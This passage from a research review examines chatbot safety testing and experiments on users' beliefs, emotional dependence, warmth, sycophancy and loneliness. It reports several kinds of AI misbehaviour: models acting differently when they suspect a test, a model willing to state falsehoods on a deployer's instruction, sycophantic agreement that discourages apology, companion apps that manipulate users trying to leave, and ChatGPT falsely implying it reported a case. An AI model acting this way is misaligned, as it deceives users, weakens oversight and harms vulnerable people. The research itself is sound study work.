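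Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because an error in a note can affect the user's later chats. For example, a novelist who once asked about poisons for a plot could find ChatGPT's replies unusually cautious a few days later and not know why. In everyday chats, however, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

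Summaries would seem to suit dependence well, since exclusive attachment usually takes many conversations to develop, but OpenAI mentions only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Summaries that track dependence would also be more intrusive. A warning sign of suicide can fit into one line that expires, whereas noticing that someone has gradually stopped mentioning her friends would take a record of her emotional life over months, which many users might find worse than the dependence itself.

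The notes also complicate what users need to know about the system. A user who assumes every new chat starts from nothing is wrong, though the mistake may do no harm.

### Stricter limits for teenagers

OpenAI sets lower thresholds for emotional reliance when it believes a user is under 18. Under OpenAI's August 2026 card, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher, counselor or other trusted person. The company also limits what teenagers see, encourages breaks during long sessions and gives parents some controls.

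The rule for adults is more general. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. This allows romantic roleplay with adults, provided that the model doesn't encourage the user to treat the relationship as exclusive.

OpenAI first published separate tests for under-18s in the August card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927, compared with 0.937 for the model they replaced. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. Scores on eating disorders were lower but had improved, from 0.635 to about 0.81. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional reliance.

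The teenage score of 0.921 is lower than the adult score of 0.961, but this doesn't show that the model treats teenagers worse. The rules for teenagers are stricter, so a reply that passes for an adult may fail for a 15-year-old. The adult score also comes from simulated conversations.

Anthropic instead limits claude.ai to adults, and companies that build products for minors on Claude must add their own safeguards. Both approaches depend on knowing the user's age. If ChatGPT mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, it applies the adult rules, and a 16-year-old who gets onto claude.ai is using a service designed for adults.

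### Which of the three categories the companies test

The table compares how the two companies treat the three categories, using OpenAI's cards from October 2025 and August 2026 and Anthropic's card from September 2026.

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Names and defines it as "emotional reliance"; publishes scores for adults and under-18s | No separate score in the mental health section; one finding in words about promises of availability |
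| Capability misunderstanding | No category of its own; publishes tests of factual errors | No category of its own; publishes tests of honesty and an audit that covers misleading users |
| Reputational harm | No category of its own; published scores on personal data and harassment in 2025 | No category of its own; tests related misuse, such as surveillance |

Anthropic's mental health section has scores for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. The policy experts raise dependence in a comment on disordered eating. In those conversations, the new model was less likely than its predecessor to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Anthropic considers this an improvement because it better reflects Claude's limitations and may encourage users to look for other support.

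That short comment covers two of the three harms. A promise to always be there gives the user a false belief about the system and a reason not to call anyone else. A test for such promises could therefore serve both categories and would be fairly easy to grade. Anthropic may still test for dependence and delusions even though this section has no dependence score, because it also runs a broad automated audit of Claude's behavior that covers character traits and misleading users.

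OpenAI also tests for factual errors, which are a different problem from capability misunderstanding. The October 2025 update, which greatly improved the emotional reliance score, left the model slightly less accurate on short factual questions, and its rate of invented answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52 in OpenAI's test. By August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. None of the three specifically tests what a model claims about its own memory or abilities. A more accurate model could make misplaced trust more likely, since a user who has seen it get many facts right has little reason to doubt it when it says it will alert someone.

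OpenAI's mental health test is closer to Nora's case, because it covers false beliefs and the replies that might confirm them. But the beliefs it covers are delusions. In one published example, the user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Nora's belief that the app's staff could come to her aid was an ordinary mistake about a product, and she showed no sign of illness.

In Anthropic's honesty tests, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instruction to assert something false, if it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. A deployer might instruct the assistant to tell users that it remembers everything they share, because this sounds friendlier than "I keep a half-page summary". The model might well see no harm in this and comply. The user's false belief would then come from the deployer's instruction, and training the model to describe its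 memory correctly would not be enough to prevent it.

The published tests closest to reputational harm cover harms to third parties. In the October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that its score on personal data rose from 0.876 to 0.908 and its score on threatening harassment from 0.653 to 0.706. The corresponding table of August 2026 includes neither category. The assistant's remark that Elise was manipulative would probably have passed even the older tests, since it was neither a threat nor a leak of personal data. None of the test categories covers damage to the companies' own reputations. Companies may well track that damage privately, where they have less reason to explain their definitions.

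### Simulated users and real people

Simulations only predict how a model behaves with real users if it treats simulated and real users alike. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which it calls a constitution, tell Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic released it and Fable 5.2, the successors to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema reports that 43 percent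 of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but says little about how it changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection seems fair. These were transcripts from the general audit, so the figure may be different for conversations about self-harm. If Claude is more careful when it suspects that a suicidal user is simulated, though, the 94 percent for claude.ai is too high for real users.

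Outsiders have limited means of checking what companies report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research center for AI security and safety, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but does not evaluate the models directly. A review like this can find a missing definition or an unexplained change of method, but not an error in a score.

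Even an accurate score would measure only the replies, not their effect on the people who receive them. The man who prefers AIs to real people may call a friend after reading ChatGPT's kind answer, or stay for another hour because of it, and the score would be the same.

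## Experiments on what users misunderstand

Researchers have to ask users what they believe about a chatbot after reading its replies. Capability misunderstanding covers beliefs about how often the system is right, what it remembers, what actions it can take, and whether it feels or understands anything. Experiments can test all four. The best evidence concerns accuracy and feelings. There is much less evidence about memory and actions, which were the subjects of Nora's mistakes.

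### How accurate users think the system is

If a user expects 85 percent of a chatbot's answers to be right and only 70 percent are, the user is overconfident by 15 points. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured such gaps with 301 American participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

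On the exam questions, participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so they contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' explanations didn't convey.

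The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions where the models had low confidence in their answers, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of its set right. Someone who knew roughly how accurate GPT-3.5 usually was could have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at spotting the wrong answers.

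In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

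Better estimates did not lead to better decisions, however. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can check it elsewhere.

People can also be too sure of their conclusions after reading a model's explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), users who judged claims with the help of such explanations reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong.

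### How a better model can close the gap

A developer can close the gap between users' beliefs about a model's accuracy and its actual accuracy by improving the model, without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose a user reads 100 answers and finds half of them especially convincing. The user gives those a 95 percent chance of being right and the rest 75 percent, for an average of 85 percent. If the old model is right 70 percent of the time in both halves, the average gap is 15 percentage points. If a new model is right 85 percent of the time in both halves and the user gives the same estimates, the average gap is zero.

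| Answers | User expects | Old model | Gap | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most convincing | 95% | 70% | 25 points too high | 85% | 10 points too high |
| Other 50 | 75% | 70% | 5 points too high | 85% | 10 points too low |
| All 100 | 85% | 70% | 15 points too high | 85% | None |

The overall gap disappears, but the user has learned nothing and still trusts the convincing answers too much. Steyvers and colleagues therefore use the "expected calibration error", which groups answers by the user's confidence and averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, counting both overconfidence and underconfidence. Here it falls only from 15 points (0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 5) to 10. If a later model got 95 percent right, the same user would underestimate its accuracy by 10 points on average.

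The three models in the experiment are long out of date, so the size of the gap they produced is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026. Users may well still have trouble recognizing a wrong answer.

### Accuracy in long conversations

A user who judges a chatbot by its first few answers may be wrong about how it performs later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models a task in one message with having a simulated user reveal it piece by piece. Revealing the task gradually lowered performance by an average of 39 percent across 15 models and six kinds of task. The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but mainly, their results varied much more between attempts at the same task. Models often guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, produced an answer too early, and then relied on it.

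Newer models have improved only a little on this test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a drop of 33 percent in models from GPT-5 onward, although some lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models lose accuracy even when they can look up documents.

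*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The models that did best with the whole task in one message weren't necessarily the ones that held up best in conversation. To test whether a model's own earlier replies were causing problems, the researchers replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again. This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 48 percent of 157 failed conversations on pass-or-fail tasks, replacing a single reply turned the failure into a success. Some of those successes may have come just from trying again, although a check on one model found a benefit beyond that. A user who keeps correcting a confused chatbot might do better to start a new chat.

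The decline also appears with questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Someone who judged GPT-5 by its first answer would overrate its third by about 16 points. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

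*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models' loss of performance comes from the exchange with the user rather than a lack of ability. Adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions recovered much of the loss. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100 percent of it. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models to hold back when they lack information, which could also correct users' beliefs by showing them that something is missing.

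These tests measure models, mostly with simulated users. They show that people should often trust a model less as a conversation goes on, but they don't measure whether people do.

### Whether warm models make more errors

A friendly tone could make people trust a model more while making the model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect on accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten in a warmer style, then asked the models factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

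As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggested that warmth was the cause.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They used a larger set of the same kind of conversations and also trained models on a version with the original replies unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies also made models worse, sometimes by as much as training on warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests. When they trained on examples closer to the tests, most of the damage disappeared, even with warm replies.

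However, their own results still suggest a problem with warmth. One test measures whether a model under pressure sticks to what it otherwise treats as true. After the better-matched training, all three of their models scored lower on this test with uniformly warm replies than with a tone suited to each task. Qwen3 8B, for example, scored 0.22 with uniform warmth and 0.51 with the suited tone. Warmth probably isn't the only cause of the errors Ibrahim and colleagues found, but using it everywhere still seems to do some harm. Developers could avoid much of that harm by training models to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

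Evidence that warmth makes people trust a model more is weaker. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and eager to build a relationship, and others cold and formal. People found the warm versions more likeable but not more helpful. Helpfulness is only a rough stand-in for accuracy, so people may still have trusted the warm versions' facts more.

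### Memory and actions

The same trial comes closest to testing Nora's belief about memory. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model with or without access to their earlier chats. On a 100-point scale, people rated the model's memory at 83.6 when it had access and 33.0 when it didn't, so most could tell the difference. But when the model had no access, people rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalized than the cold ones, which suggests that a friendly manner alone can give people the impression that the model remembers them.

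This is how Nora might have come to believe that her assistant knew everything she had told it. But the ratings don't show what people thought the system had stored. A user can correctly sense that a chatbot remembers something without knowing whether it keeps full transcripts or half a page, or whether anyone at the company can read what it keeps.

Models also differ in how much they can use from earlier in a conversation. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 kept 94 percent of its correct answers deep into a conversation, while several open models lost far more. Some models also indicated that they could answer when they couldn't do so correctly, which could easily mislead users about the model's memory. Few people who use an app like Nora's know which model is behind it, so experience with one chatbot is a poor guide to another's memory.

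The experiments closest to testing users' beliefs about a chatbot's actions again measure models. The tasks used by Li and colleagues include 105 in which the model must issue the right command to another program. In *Found in Conversation*, five models scored between 28 and 45 percent on such tasks when the instructions came in pieces, and between 66 and 89 percent after training. If a user already believed the model could do these tasks, that belief would have become more accurate after the training, even if the user had learned nothing.

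Training can't make every such belief true. Nora's assistant might have written a perfect alert to the app's staff, but the app had no way to deliver it and nobody to receive it. A chatbot can also describe an action that never took place, as when ChatGPT led a user named Allan Brooks to believe that it had reported his case.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the mistake that left Nora waiting. Researchers would let people chat with an assistant about a bad week, then ask how likely it is that the assistant can call the police, notify the company or write to their doctor. For some participants, the assistant would also say "I'll let someone know". The researchers would then compare the answers with the tools the assistant actually has.

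### Whether users think chatbots feel or understand

It is harder to check whether a chatbot has feelings than whether it has a memory. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points to wide agreement among experts that current chatbots aren't conscious, though some consider the evidence inconclusive. A user who is sure that a chatbot is conscious goes beyond the evidence, but it is less safe to label this belief false than it is to label Nora's beliefs false. People often confuse consciousness with sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience.

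Kirk and colleagues separated the impression that AI is conscious from the belief that it really is. After four weeks, people who used warm versions of the AI scored 11 points higher on the impression than people who used cold versions, and 5 points higher on the belief. Most still thought AI wasn't truly conscious. Having emotional rather than political conversations also strengthened the impression, as did using a model with memory.

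A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered the questions a month later. The warm versions made no detectable difference to their belief in real consciousness, so the change seems to need repeated use. The comparison is imperfect because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one session or to the full month. They also measured beliefs only at the end of the month, so it isn't clear when the beliefs changed.

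People felt better understood by the warm versions, but in every group this feeling declined over the four weeks, so repeated use doesn't simply make a chatbot seem more human. People also rated each week whether they saw the AI as a friend or a tool, and their views settled within the first week.

Surveys find much larger differences between the users of different products. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of the companion app Replika rated their chatbot's sentience more than a standard deviation higher than ChatGPT users rated theirs. Replika's design may encourage this belief, but people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also prefer Replika. Chatbots sometimes say they are sentient. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant misjudged the chatbot's sentience, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings in all but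 one participant's logs.

### Reminders that the system is a machine

The usual remedy is to remind users that they are talking to a machine. New York, for example, requires companion apps to do so at least every three hours and to add that the companion can't feel human emotion. Supporters expect people who remember this to become less dependent. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, suggests that a single notice may not be enough, because people readily see a mind in anything that talks fluently. It proposes repeated reminders that fit the context, including during emotional exchanges.

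Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. People in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment instead of weakening it.

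Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might also hurt users. Someone who feels alone could become lonelier when told that their only support isn't a person. In the most extreme case, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that a suicidal user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died. In an interview for Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026), Campos-Castillo supports reminders in principle but wants research on their wording and timing.

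There is good evidence that users often know they are talking to a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary knew, and *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found people who attached emotional importance to these conversations "despite knowing they are artificial". This knowledge may sometimes be painful. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a chatbot how sad it was to be venting to an AI for lack of anyone else. But no official reminder had prompted that thought, so the example doesn't show that a reminder would make such a person feel worse.

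The experimental evidence is indirect and mixed. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) cites research in which people found empathetic messages convincing until they learned that an AI had written them. Disclosure can therefore change how a message feels, at least to someone who didn't already know its source. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, another review, cites evidence that a chatbot that admits its shortcomings may gain more trust and engagement. Neither result shows how repeated reminders affect lonely people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Finding out would take a trial that randomly assigns such users to different reminders and follows them for months.

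Specific information looks more promising than a general reminder. In the calibration experiments, "I am not sure" helped people because it applied to a particular answer. Nora already knew that her assistant was software, so a reminder every three hours would have told her nothing new. A notice about what the app can't do would have been more useful. The app should probably have shown it when she first opened it, with a number to call, because learning in the middle of a crisis that nobody is coming could itself be distressing.

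### What short experiments leave out

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues judged answers to questions they hadn't chosen, in a single sitting that, judging by their pay, lasted between 25 and 40 minutes. A regular user has months to discover a chatbot's mistakes, but will notice only some of them. Someone given the wrong opening hours for a shop finds out on arriving, while someone given bad advice about a friendship may never know. Trust built on answers that users can easily check could easily carry over to answers they can't, and a test with 40 exam or trivia questions wouldn't detect this.

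A short experiment can miss some effects and exaggerate others. If the trial by Kirk and colleagues had ended after one session, it would have missed the change in beliefs about consciousness and exaggerated the appeal of warm models. People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference was only 4 points by the twentieth session.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that longer trials also have problems, because participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their chats. A belief like Nora's, that the app's staff could step in, would be especially hard to reproduce in a trial because participants know that someone really may be reading.

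## Experiments on emotional dependence

A survey can't easily show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people turn to chatbots. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the assignment. This applies only to what the researchers assign. If participants choose how long to chat, a link between their hours and their loneliness is as ambiguous as it would be in a survey.

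Several of the trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk with a neutral chatbot voice or talk with a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

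The revised version of the paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The first version, from March 2025, was more complicated and received much more attention. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarized the trial and OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT conversations. It linked voice to better well-being when used briefly and to worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the claims about brief and prolonged use were less secure than the word "trial" suggested.

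In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for later events that affect both use and loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier.

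The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight average drop in loneliness between the beginning and the end might have happened anyway. Participants used the chatbot for a little over five minutes a day on average, so the trial is weak evidence about someone like Nora, who spent whole evenings with her assistant.

### Warm models and attachment

Kirk and colleagues found clearer differences in their four-week trial of warm and cold models. Each week, participants rated their attachment on 100-point scales. Compared with the cold models, the warm ones raised ratings by 10 points for feeling understood and by 6 points for sadness that the week's conversations were over. They raised ratings for reliance on the model and comfort in confiding in it by less than 3 points each.

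Conversation topic affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated government policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Warmth also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points, and emotional topics did so by 7.5 points.

Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with the warmest. On a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version), it peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 on this scale. A developer that made such a model a little friendlier would therefore have moved it toward the peak.

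After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 either way, which rules out all but very small effects at this level of use. The groups also did not differ significantly in social health, a measure combining loneliness and social connectedness. Warm models lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the lift shrank over the month.

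People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Compared with the separate, non-randomized group that had only one session, those who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed emotional topics had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues tentatively suggest that the emotional conversations took the place of something more useful.

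### What the questionnaires count as dependence

"Sadness that the conversations are over" is a questionable measure of dependence. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," but someone could feel the same way when an enjoyable evening class ends. Kirk and colleagues' reliance score has a similar problem. It combines wanting to talk to the AI between sessions with having used its information or advice, so a person who followed a good suggestion about sleep would score higher.

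Researchers have mostly adapted such scales from work on other attachments. Mitchell and colleagues list chatbot questionnaires that cover compulsive use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioral dependency. These add to older questionnaires on how people attach to each other. Addiction researchers often ask whether people think about an activity when they aren't doing it, or turn to it when they feel low. These are reasonable warning signs for gambling, where the losses are obvious, but an enthusiastic chatbot user who is doing fine may show them too. Enthusiasm alone doesn't meet Nguyen and colleagues' definition of overreliance, and some psychologists doubt that "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful idea at all.

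Kirk and colleagues try to distinguish dependence from enjoyment by separating "liking" from "wanting". If people simply enjoyed the chatbot, the two should rise and fall together, but in some addictions people keep wanting something they like less and less. Over the month, users found the warm models less engaging but felt sadder at parting from them, which the researchers read as an early sign of dependence. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may have been a reaction to the ending more than a steadily growing need.

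They also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less. The method partly explains this figure. Wanting rose in about 68 percent of participants and liking fell in about 41 percent, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28 percent (0.68 × 0.41) would have landed in this group by chance.

The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one. When the model was warm and the topics were emotional, the estimate was one in 11. They used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Nobody yet knows whether people with this pattern later have problems.

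Observing what people do avoids some problems with questionnaires. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it only once. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting, averaging 66 points against 36, so the two measures seem to capture something in common. But people also said goodbye to the coldest version surprisingly often, and the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Some participants probably said goodbye just to be polite.

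### Goodbyes on companion apps

Chatbots on commercial companion apps sometimes make it difficult for users to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play a human user on six apps. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 answers to this goodbye from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. The 37 percent figure that the CDT team cites comes from this study.

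The team then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. Someone who stays to argue with a clingy chatbot adds to the app's usage figures without being attached to it, which is another reason not to treat time spent as a measure of dependence.

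These experiments covered only the minutes after a user said goodbye, so they don't show whether someone who receives such replies every night for a year becomes more dependent or gets annoyed and deletes the app. Removing the tactics still seems an easy decision, since users would lose nothing they enjoy.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

De Freitas has also produced some of the best-known evidence in favor of AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to AI, describes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, after a single session and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Participants seemed to feel less lonely because they felt heard.

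Other results in the review are more mixed. In one trial, texting daily with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison slightly favored the humans, because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In a six-week study, college students who used a companion designed for wellness reported better emotional and general well-being than students who received neither the app nor a substitute, so some of the difference could come from expecting the app to help.

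In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial like this would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

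The groups differed on one measure: on days 7 and 14, the Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the word-game group. By day 21, the difference was no longer significant. A chatbot might increase the wish for company or fail to satisfy it, and this scale cannot distinguish between the two.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who began with a stronger wish for company saw Replika as more humanlike, and that people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers find this worrying because more and more people want connection. But the reported effects were mostly favorable, and participants' scores on a separate social health scale did not change with how humanlike they found the chatbot. They may have believed that Replika was helping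 their relationships when it was making little difference.

### Agreeable chatbots and other people

A chatbot can also affect relationships by taking the user's side, as Nora's assistant did about Elise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. Their 2025 preprint gives details of two of the experiments.

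In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterward that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, by about 0.5 points. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI's reply to it. The effects were two to three times as large, perhaps because it is easier to change people's minds about a stranger's conflict than about their own.

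People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The word "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to these results. Wanting to use the model again after one agreeable conversation is a plausible first step toward dependence, but people often plan to return to things they like without being dependent on them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help a friend, because flattery could do the most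 harm there.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people who used the neutral version, an effect of 0.19 SD. Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD. But they spent as much time with other people, and the version had no significant effect on how well they felt other people understood them. It also didn't change their emotional well-being compared with the other two versions.

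Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction dropped because friends may seem less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that understands everything at the first attempt. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. The explanation fits the data, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure. People without a chatbot also didn't take the weekly surveys that measured it, so the trial can't show whether even a neutral chatbot lowers satisfaction.

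Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional test with 1,099 people and found that, after one conversation, a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that users became surer of being right. The comparison chatbots probably explain much of the difference. Ibrahim's neutral version neither agreed nor disagreed with the user, whereas in Cheng's invented conflicts the alternative reply shared the crowd's view that the user was in the wrong. Some of the apparent harm from flattery in Cheng's experiment may therefore reflect the benefit of being contradicted. If so, developers who merely stop a model from flattering users may not make them any readier to apologize.

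### Taking the chatbot away

Most of these trials give people a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a trial in which 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, one group stopped for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

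Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 SD. They also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Neither emotional state nor general well-being changed significantly, and people worked for about as long as before.

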